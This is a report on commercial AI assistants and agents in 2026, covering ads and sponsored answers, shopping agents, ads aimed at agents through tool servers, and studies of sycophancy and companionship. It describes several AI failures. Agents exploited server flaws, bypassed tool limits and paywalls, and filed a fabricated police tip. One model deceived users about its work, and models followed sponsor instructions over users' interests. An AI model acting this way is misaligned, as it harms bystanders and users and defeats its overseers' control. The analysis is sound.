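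ChatGPT shows labelled ads, but nobody has publicly documented paid influence inside the answers of a major assistant. The survey of ad formats found no production system that openly auctions places in generated text. SE Ranking found that in 96.4% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an answer can favour a company without citing it. Some of the overlap in the remaining 3.6% is bound to be coincidence. Booking.com, for example, bought 63% of the travel ads in the sample and would appear in many travel answers anyway.

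A subtle bias is hard to detect from outside, because an assistant may recommend expensive options for reasons unrelated to payment. In an experiment by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average when the user's profile suggested wealth, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). An outsider who found the same pattern in an assistant with ads might wrongly blame the advertisers.

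A gradual shift towards shopping in an assistant's answers would be the hardest change to observe, because no single answer would reveal it. It could happen without anyone intending it, the same way flattery did in GPT-4o. If a company counts ad income when it judges A/B tests, versions that turn conversations towards shopping will tend to win. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this. Its promise that ads do not influence answers would not clearly rule it out, because no ad would have influenced any particular answer.

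### Do people notice sponsored answers?

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that wove personalised product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants often failed to recognise the ads, even when the answer carried a disclosure. Once they knew about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive and trusted the answers less. To change their settings, they typed requests into the chat and ignored the controls behind the disclosure notice. A label that works on a web page may therefore do little in a conversation. The experiment was small, and it is better evidence of what people noticed and thought than of what they would buy.

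Generated ads are also harder to inspect. Advertisers have traditionally shown the same message to large groups of people, as Wu and Bao (2025) observed in *Advertising in AI systems*. A model can write a new message for each reader, so a regulator who looks at one person's version learns little about the others.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares ways of fitting ads into answers by showing people two versions and asking which reads more smoothly, which has the more visible ad, which they would be more likely to click and which feels less manipulative. The separate questions are useful because a version can do better on one quality and worse on another. A company that trained a model only on smoothness and clicks might well end up with ads that people fail to notice.

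A mild instruction is enough to make many models favour a sponsor. Addison Wu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington gave 23 models such an instruction and a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. According to a summary by Goodie, a marketing company, 18 of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
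|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the table is not evidence of how these companies run their products. It does show that a company could introduce paid recommendations by adding a line to the hidden text that precedes each conversation, without retraining the model or visibly changing the app. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that training can make them more resistant, though even the most resistant model followed the instruction more than a quarter of the time.

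### Who sees the ads

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Sorelle Friedler, Emma Lurie, Danaé Metaxa and Ro Encarnación, may be the only audit of ads in a working chatbot. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa presented it to a wider public that October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

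The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and about 57% came from retail and information businesses. There were roughly three ads per hundred conversations, far fewer than SE Ranking found, probably in part because SE Ranking asked only commercial questions.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an ad were multiplied by 0.98. If that relationship holds over a wider range, an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood would have

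0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

times the odds of an account from a $50,000 one. Rounding in the published ratio alone means that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit did not establish what caused the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the system may have valued some audiences more highly. The gap is probably wider among real users than among the simulated accounts, because people with more money can buy a plan without ads. This complicates the argument that ads widen access, since the people they are meant to help also see the most of them. Whether those people benefit overall depends on what the ads lead them to buy, which the audit did not measure.

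### Will weak returns lead to more intrusive ads?

Kaiser and Schulze found that, in the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in sales on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. A shop could pay about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click and still earn the same return as on Google. The largest account with publicly known prices paid $1.72 per click, nearly twice the average sales per visit, before counting the cost of the goods. OpenAI's own example of a shop that earned three times its spending is weak evidence about the typical advertiser, because the company selling the ads chose it.

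The two researchers also asked whether ads had made ChatGPT less useful to shops in other ways. OpenAI introduced ads country by country and reached the European Union only on 24 August 2026, so they could use the EU as a comparison group. Using data from 1,898 shops over 60 weeks, they compared unpaid visits from ChatGPT, which come from links in its ordinary answers, with unpaid visits from Google. After ads arrived in a country, unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6 to 8%, though the visitors who still came bought as often as before.

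This is the best outside evidence that ads changed how people use ChatGPT, but it has at least two explanations. Some people may have trusted or used ChatGPT less, which would contradict OpenAI's statement that ads had no effect on trust. Or they may have clicked the ad instead of a link in the answer, which would be harmless to users but would mean shops were paying for visitors they used to get for free.

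Poor returns could push OpenAI towards more intrusive ads. This is an inference, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. According to Rijo, OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 in ad income per free user. If a click is worth $0.26, each free user would have to click about 150 ads a year, or three a week. At the $1.72 advertisers have been paying, 23 clicks a year would be enough, but they are unlikely to overpay for long. Prices per thousand views had already fallen from a reported $60 at launch to between $15 and $40 by the time ads reached Canada, according to The Keyword. OpenAI can show more ads, make each one more effective or put them where they get more attention, and the most valuable place for an ad is in the answer itself.

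OpenAI also has reasons for restraint. Its ad income roughly doubled between the end of August and late November with the ad cards still below the answers, so the existing format has room to grow. Ads inside answers could drive away subscribers or business customers, putting at risk far more income than OpenAI currently earns from advertising. Kaiser and Schulze warn in their own fact sheet that fixing the ads could drive users away from ChatGPT. More and better-targeted ads therefore seem likelier than paid answers in the next year or two.

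### Commissions on sales

Before OpenAI sold ads, Altman preferred the idea of an affiliate fee, which is a commission for sending a customer to a shop. In an interview quoted by DesignRush, he said the company would never take money to change a product's placement, but might charge "like a 2% affiliate fee" when someone bought something they had found through ChatGPT's research tool.

At a 2% commission, the company would earn $6 on a $300 television and $12 on a $600 one, several times the price of an ad click. If all paying shops paid the same rate, the company would have no reason to prefer one of them over another for the same television at the same price. It would still gain from recommending the more expensive model and from leaving out shops that pay nothing. If shops could offer higher rates, they would in effect be bidding for the recommendation.

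A commission also removes the separation between advertising and advice that OpenAI's advertising rules depend on. An ad appears in its own card, which the user can ignore, whereas a commission gives the company a financial interest in the recommendation itself. However, shops commonly cancel the commission when a customer returns the goods, which gives the company some reason to recommend things that people will keep.

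OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, so for ChatGPT this is still a question about incentives. But some of the outside tools that agents consult already return affiliate links. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found an explicit sponsored label on only 9.3% of the paid items they collected.

### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, gave the broadest version of the worry in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024). Social media companies sell people's attention. Chaudhary and Penn argue that conversational AI makes it possible to sell early knowledge of what a person plans to do and the chance to influence the plan as it forms, which they consider more valuable. Someone who tells an assistant they are tired and overworked may be weeks away from booking a holiday. In an intention economy, a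 travel company could pay to reach that person first, and the assistant could gently encourage them to take a trip.

OpenAI's pitch to advertisers comes close to the first half of this thesis. In August the company told them that people explain to ChatGPT what they want, what matters to them and what limits they face, so they discover a product and decide on it in one place. But showing a hotel ad to someone planning a trip is not very different from what search engines have done for decades. The thesis is new only if assistants can predict intentions much better than search engines can, or can change them.

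In current sales data, visits from ChatGPT ads are worth about a third as much as visits from Google. They should be worth more if conversations reveal users' intentions unusually well. SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt. This is rough evidence that conversations do not give advertisers that advantage in 2026, but it is not decisive. The answer may have settled the user's question before the ad appeared, and ChatGPT shows ads only to people on its cheapest plans, who may have less to spend.

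Testing whether assistants change people's intentions would take an experiment. OpenAI could withhold ads from a random group of users for several months, then compare what the two groups asked about and bought afterwards, including purchases that did not follow a click. If people who had seen hotel ads later planned more trips than those who hadn't, the ads would have shaped their intentions rather than only serving existing ones. Ordinary advertising also does this to some extent, so a third group should see the same ads on a normal website. OpenAI already has much of the necessary data, including the conversations and the sales reported by tracking software that many advertisers install.

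## What new risks come when assistants act on their own?

An ad in ChatGPT can only encourage someone to book a hotel, but an agent can make the booking. A user has a chance to notice an assistant's wrong answer before acting on it, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the hotel may charge the card before the user notices. The mistake can also affect people who never agreed to deal with the product, such as the clerk who has to undo the booking.

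Users also see less of what happened. Someone who delegates a trip booking may see only a short summary, without the prices, cancellation terms and rejected hotels they would have seen by booking it themselves. The software that did the work writes that summary, which can be false. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which relays reporting by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* described the decision as a delay. Williams and colleagues had seen the same fault emerge in their simulated travel bookings two years earlier. OpenAI caught the fault in testing, but a customer would have had trouble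 noticing it. The company built dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer in the cloud and works across the apps its owner connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the owner gives the dot goals and defines what it may do without asking, partly through settings called Custom Rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promises owners that they are "always in control". Owners must approve purchases made through Wallet.

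Much of what dots do unprompted is watching and searching. In OpenAI's examples, a dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, watches for apartments, or keeps finding sales leads for a small business. Newton's dot also dealt with other people. It declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed, but the bookkeeper and the radio show had not chosen to deal with his software.

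Approval steps protect owners only if the owners read the requests. An agent that asks about everything saves little time, and its owner gets used to clicking yes, while one that seldom asks takes more actions that nobody sees. OpenAI presumably knows how often dots' owners refuse a request and how quickly they approve one, and those two figures would show whether owners are really deciding.

Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI had at first limited dots to Pro subscribers because they used a lot of computing power and a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. The December expansion also brought dots to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and OpenAI switched them on by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan.

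OpenAI's best-known competitor in agents is Meta, whose agent Muse is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Muse will one day rank alongside Instagram and WhatsApp and that the company will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots connect to the workplace programs Slack and Microsoft Teams and that people will eventually be able to use them by text message. Smaller companies sell similar agents, such as Town for office work and Instinct for personal errands.

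### Unintended actions on real websites

The most detailed public record of agents going wrong comes from a developer's own tests. On 9 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described four kinds of action that it had not intended:

- using basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
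- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using outside link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

The cases that Anthropic described in detail all began as ordinary tasks, such as web research, scientific analysis and form-filling, rather than as attacks, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary. In one, a model needed a public analysis tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in the server to run the calculation anyway. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it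 works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Training is a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, and if exploiting a loophole earns the reward, the model can learn to look for loopholes elsewhere. Anthropic filters such cases out of training but does not claim to catch them all. Commercial demand creates similar pressure, because customers who pay for finished errands will probably prefer an agent that seldom gives up.

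Anthropic found most of the cases by reading records of its own tests, starting in July. It looked first at cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off, then at tests in which it had deliberately left access on. It initially searched for incidents as serious as those it had disclosed that summer, when Claude broke into outside organisations' systems, but found no more and widened the search to milder cases. The operator of a link-shortening service also reported one kind of case, which Anthropic's staff had already noticed.

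Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring, and it is changing its training. According to Park, the company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but it concedes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Switching off the internet makes the tests safer but not customers' agents, and it could make this behaviour harder to find before release.

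As far as Anthropic knows, none of the reported cases involved customer data. It searched tests and its own staff's use of Claude, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Claude does such things for customers. Evaluations also repeat the same task hundreds or thousands of times, which makes rare behaviour easier to find but makes the number of cases a poor guide to ordinary use.

One of the form cases shows how a practice exercise can reach real officials. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load. Anthropic itself has not named any agency. Cross also reported that the White House's new AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately, calling the requirement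 "not optional".

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the tip form for one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

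Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude made this up. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude left the name and contact fields empty. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had asked it to deceive the police.

The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the department about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Officers searched the records and found it only after that. The department responded that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to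 law enforcement. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources, according to an Engadget report cited by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.

Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the phone call or letter that revealed it. Mitchell reported that Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out. The police had the message but no reason to connect it with an AI company, since anonymous tips are not unusual. Anthropic had a record of what its model had done but had not yet read it. The case came to light only because the company reviewed old records and chose to publish what it found.

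A customer's agent could do the same thing with even less chance of discovery. The customer would see a summary, which might not mention the form. The company would have a record, but reading customers' records closely enough to catch a single false sentence would intrude on their privacy. The recipient would see a plausible message from a stranger. Better models may also make detection harder, because they can write more convincing messages and leave fewer fields blank.

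Websites could catch more of this if agents identified themselves reliably. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public register of what developers disclose, reports that OpenAI's earlier browsing agent attached a cryptographic signature to its requests, which websites could check. It adds that the same requests could also carry the ordinary label of a Chrome browser, so a small public office that did not know about the signature would have taken the agent for a person.

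### Whose interests does a shopping agent serve?

A shopping agent acts for its user, but the company that runs it, the shops and the makers of its tools may all earn money from its choices. Meta's commission on purchases made through Muse gives it an interest in users completing purchases and spending more, whereas OpenAI, for now, mainly benefits from keeping subscribers. An agent can also serve its user badly without any payment influencing its choices, because the underlying model chooses products in odd ways.

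Researchers study those habits in simulated shops, where they can change one thing at a time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had several leading models shop in it by looking at the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews, "sponsored" tags and store endorsements. If a product sells more often in one position than in another, the position must be the cause.

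All the models favoured products in the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. They were less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag and more likely to choose one endorsed by the store. Price and ratings affected their choices in the same direction as they affect people's, but far more strongly in some models than in others. A product could gain substantial market share when another AI made small changes to its description to suit the buying model, even though the product itself was no better.

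If agents avoid items marked as sponsored, sellers lose sales by labelling them honestly and gain a reason to pay for the store's own endorsement. A seller who wanted agents' business would rewrite product descriptions and seek endorsements before cutting prices. Because models differ in their choices, a company could also redirect a great deal of spending just by replacing the model behind its agent.

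In the initial experiments for *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had 100 agents acting for customers deal with 300 acting for businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Results got sharply worse when the agents had more options to sort through. Every model also had a strong bias towards the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

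To get a feel for that number, suppose an agent has two equally good offers and is 10 times as likely to take the first. The first seller wins

10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

of the sales, and at 30 times the share is about 97%. Businesses would then compete on speed. A customer who expected the agent to haggle would in practice be buying from whoever answered first.

The models in both experiments are about a year old, and newer ones may shop better. Taking the first offer is also easy to correct, for instance by making the agent wait for several proposals before it chooses. The experiments are most useful as tests that a company could repeat with every new model, because a shopper who sees only one purchase cannot tell whether the agent chose the product for its quality or for its position on the page.

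### Ads that only the agent sees

Agents look things up through outside tools, most of them connected by a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If someone asks an agent for running shoes, the model queries a tool server, perhaps run by a shop or a price-comparison service, and receives a list of products as text. A paid item in that list is an ad aimed at the model. The user learns that it was paid for only if the server labels it and the model passes the label on. Advertising rules in the United States and the European Union assume the person sees the label directly.

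In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common such ads are. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded with a list of their tools. They then sent generated questions to the tools that only read information. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the servers that responded (0.57%), and 226 of these returned ads in response to the questions. They also searched 122,656 software packages that people install on their own computers and found 52 that served ads.

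Most tools so far have no ads. The researchers counted 173 advertising networks that target agents, but hardly any servers used one. On about half of the 226 servers with ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, mostly as affiliate links. An affiliate link need not distort the advice, since the product might have been listed anyway. Sponsored items, which can change what the agent sees and in what order, appeared on only nine servers.

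The ads changed with the user's purpose, but their labels did not. A request to buy something brought back substantially different links from a general question on the same subject. About 42% of the ads gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid where they led. A widely used list for blocking web ads recognised only 4.5% of them, so an ordinary ad blocker would be little help.

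Pouryousef and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because another 159,724 addresses required a login. They also could not confirm payments. The share of servers is a poor guide to the share of shopping affected. If a handful of popular shopping tools carried ads, most purchases by agents could pass through them while the figure stayed below 1%. The researchers propose a standard tag on every paid item, which the app would show to the user whatever the model wrote. The label would then no longer depend on the model, but the server's owner would still have to declare the ad.

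### What developers disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from developers' own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

ChatGPT agent, the browsing agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, is among the better documented agents. According to its entry in the index, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful tasks and resist prompt injection (hidden instructions on a web page meant to take control of an agent), and switched off its memory at launch. But the compilers found no rules specific to the agent on how it should behave on other people's websites, which was the issue in Philadelphia.

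The index covers agents from 2025, so it predates dots. How much a company publishes is also an unreliable guide to its testing, since it may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long document after testing the wrong things. A published result at least lets outsiders check what it covers. Anthropic's October account was unusually open in this respect, although it omitted the organisations' names and many details.

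### What agents could be worth

The benefits may be large. Many people pay too much for internet service because they never find time to compare prices, which an agent can do every month. A booking page may not work with the equipment used by someone who is blind or cannot use a mouse, and an agent could complete the form so that they do not have to ask a relative for help. For such a user, the agent should often be compared with not booking at all.

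Whether an agent saves time depends on its errors as well as its speed. If it saves s minutes on a task, the user spends c minutes checking the result, and it makes a mistake with probability p that takes r minutes to repair, the net saving is

s − c − p × r.

If an agent saves 15 minutes per task, its work takes three minutes to check and a mistake takes two hours to repair, it saves the user time overall as long as it fails on fewer than one task in ten. That standard is easy to meet when finding a restaurant but too lax for paying rent. The calculation also leaves out other people's time, such as a hotel clerk's, which the user has no reason to count.

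A tactic that saves one customer money does not always save money when everyone uses it. A shop can afford to refund price differences because most customers never ask. If every customer's agent asked, the shop might end the policy or raise its prices. But agents could equally force prices down by making comparison effortless. Simulations can help estimate which outcome is more likely, but only comparing real prices in markets with many agents and markets with few could show which one happens.

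### From incidents to rates

The rate of Anthropic's summer break-ins depends heavily on which records are counted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed a fourth. A later search covered about 481 million records of all kinds, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower, but it counts many records in which Claude could not have reached a real system.

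It also matters whether incidents are counted per output or per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). A long task can take a hundred completions. If the true rate were 0.01% and the cases were spread evenly, about 1% of such tasks would include one. If the cases clustered in a few tasks, the share would be much lower. The published rate doesn't show which is true, but a count of affected tasks could.

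The companies running consumer agents could publish these rates without revealing anyone's affairs:

| What to count | Divided by | What the rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error or an action the user had not allowed | Tasks attempted, by type | How often agents go wrong, and at what |
| Refunds, cancellations and corrections | Actions completed | How much work people have to undo |
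| Money lost and not recovered | Money spent through agents | How costly the mistakes are |
| Confirmed complaints from outsiders | Messages and forms sent | How much harm falls on people who never agreed |

All but the first would miss errors that nobody noticed, like the tip in the spam folder. To estimate those, a company would have to pick finished tasks at random, with the users' consent, and have people check what the agent did. If the checkers found 20 errors and users had reported only five of them, the company could estimate that users report about a quarter of the agent's errors. It would also need the same figures for people doing these errands by hand, since they also book wrong flights and overlook refunds.

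## What does sustained use do to well-being and relationships?

When a person gradually comes to enjoy their friends' company less, there is no record to check, unlike when an agent books the wrong flight. Researchers can detect this change only by following people for weeks or months, and several teams have published attempts to do so since 2025.

### Does an agreeable assistant make other people less satisfying?

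*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

The longest of the five was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. About a quarter got a sycophantic AI, which agreed with them and supported their reasoning. Others got a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, or a challenging one, which raised counterarguments. The rest had no AI. The three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants who had an AI talked to it 12 times about personal matters. They chose from topics that involved something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting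 sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI (d = 0.20). They spent no less time with others, but they became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI. The gap between that inclination and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

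Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The researchers assigned the AI at random but not the feeling of being understood, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself. They also tested a rival explanation, that the AI had turned users against people in their lives by taking their side in quarrels. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

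The satisfaction result needs to be replicated because it was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice over human advice differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Participants in the sycophantic group felt just as well understood by other people, were just as humble about their own opinions and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Two commercial assistants would probably differ less than the trial's two AIs, because the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage and used a second step to remove ordinary validation from the neutral AI. However, the trial's AI forgot each conversation when it ended, and a commercial assistant with memory might seem even more understanding.

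### Why do people choose agreement?

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three AIs, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

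This preference gives companies a commercial reason to build agreeable models, and letting users choose a style would not remove that incentive. But nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two AIs, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely to value its objectivity.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed through experiments on quarrels that an AI's advice can affect a third person. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 Reddit posts from a forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their past with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of their conduct.

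After eight rounds of conversation, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People still rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

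The comparison makes these effects look larger than flattery alone would. One AI told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people contrite. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral AI and detected no effect on blame, which is a reason to suspect that criticism contributed to the difference, although the two teams measured different things.

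It is also unclear how often participants owed the apologies they didn't make. Reddit readers had already judged the person to be at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

The most often cited trial on this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The team asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and analysed the results for 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on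 the chatbot and problematic use.

In the first report, from March 2025, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent. In the updated report, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. Claims that the trial shows voice assistants ease loneliness, or that personal conversations cause it, therefore rely on a superseded analysis.

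In both reports, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result is observational even though the trial was randomised, because participants were randomly assigned a format and topic but chose how long to keep talking after their five minutes.

People may use a chatbot more because they have become lonelier, so a link between heavy use and loneliness does not establish that the use caused it. Suppose two equally lonely women start the month with the same version of ChatGPT. In the second week, one loses touch with her closest friend and starts talking to the chatbot for half an hour each evening. She ends the month lonelier than the other woman. Correcting for loneliness at the start would not remove the link between heavy use and loneliness, because both women began with the same score. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes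 a study in which students tended to begin supportive conversations with a chatbot when they were already lonely or in a bad mood. Those who did so often did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

The chatbot could still have made the woman's loneliness worse, but the trial cannot show whether it did. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether five minutes of daily use left people better or worse off than no use.

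Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Living with AI Companions*) followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, and also to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. This continued use was associated with lower well-being at that point, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey.

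The researchers propose that AI companions displace human company. In their data, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

standard deviations of well-being, which is very little. Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between use and well-being. Their own estimates do not support the word "mainly". The part of the link that did not run through in-person contact was −0.06, or about three times as large, although it was not statistically significant.

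The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it fell after people started using the chatbots or had always been low. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use, and the team adjusted for the differences it had recorded. The study does not establish that chatbots displace in-person contact, but it is a good reason to run a long trial to test whether they do.

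### Attachment can grow while enjoyment fades

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials in the United Kingdom that assigned people to warmer or cooler chatbots. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model from Meta to create five levels of "relationship-seeking" behaviour. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant.

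In the first trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. In the second, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. But they were 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation did not make people keener a month later.

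Warm AI also lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation than cold AI, though the lift shrank over the weeks. But after four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. Their margin of error was about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, so warmth is unlikely to have had a sizeable average benefit or harm over that period. They also found no significant difference in loneliness and social connection.

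People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have done harm, because people who had them were no worse off than people in the single-conversation trial, whereas those who discussed politics were slightly better off. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this second comparison is only suggestive.

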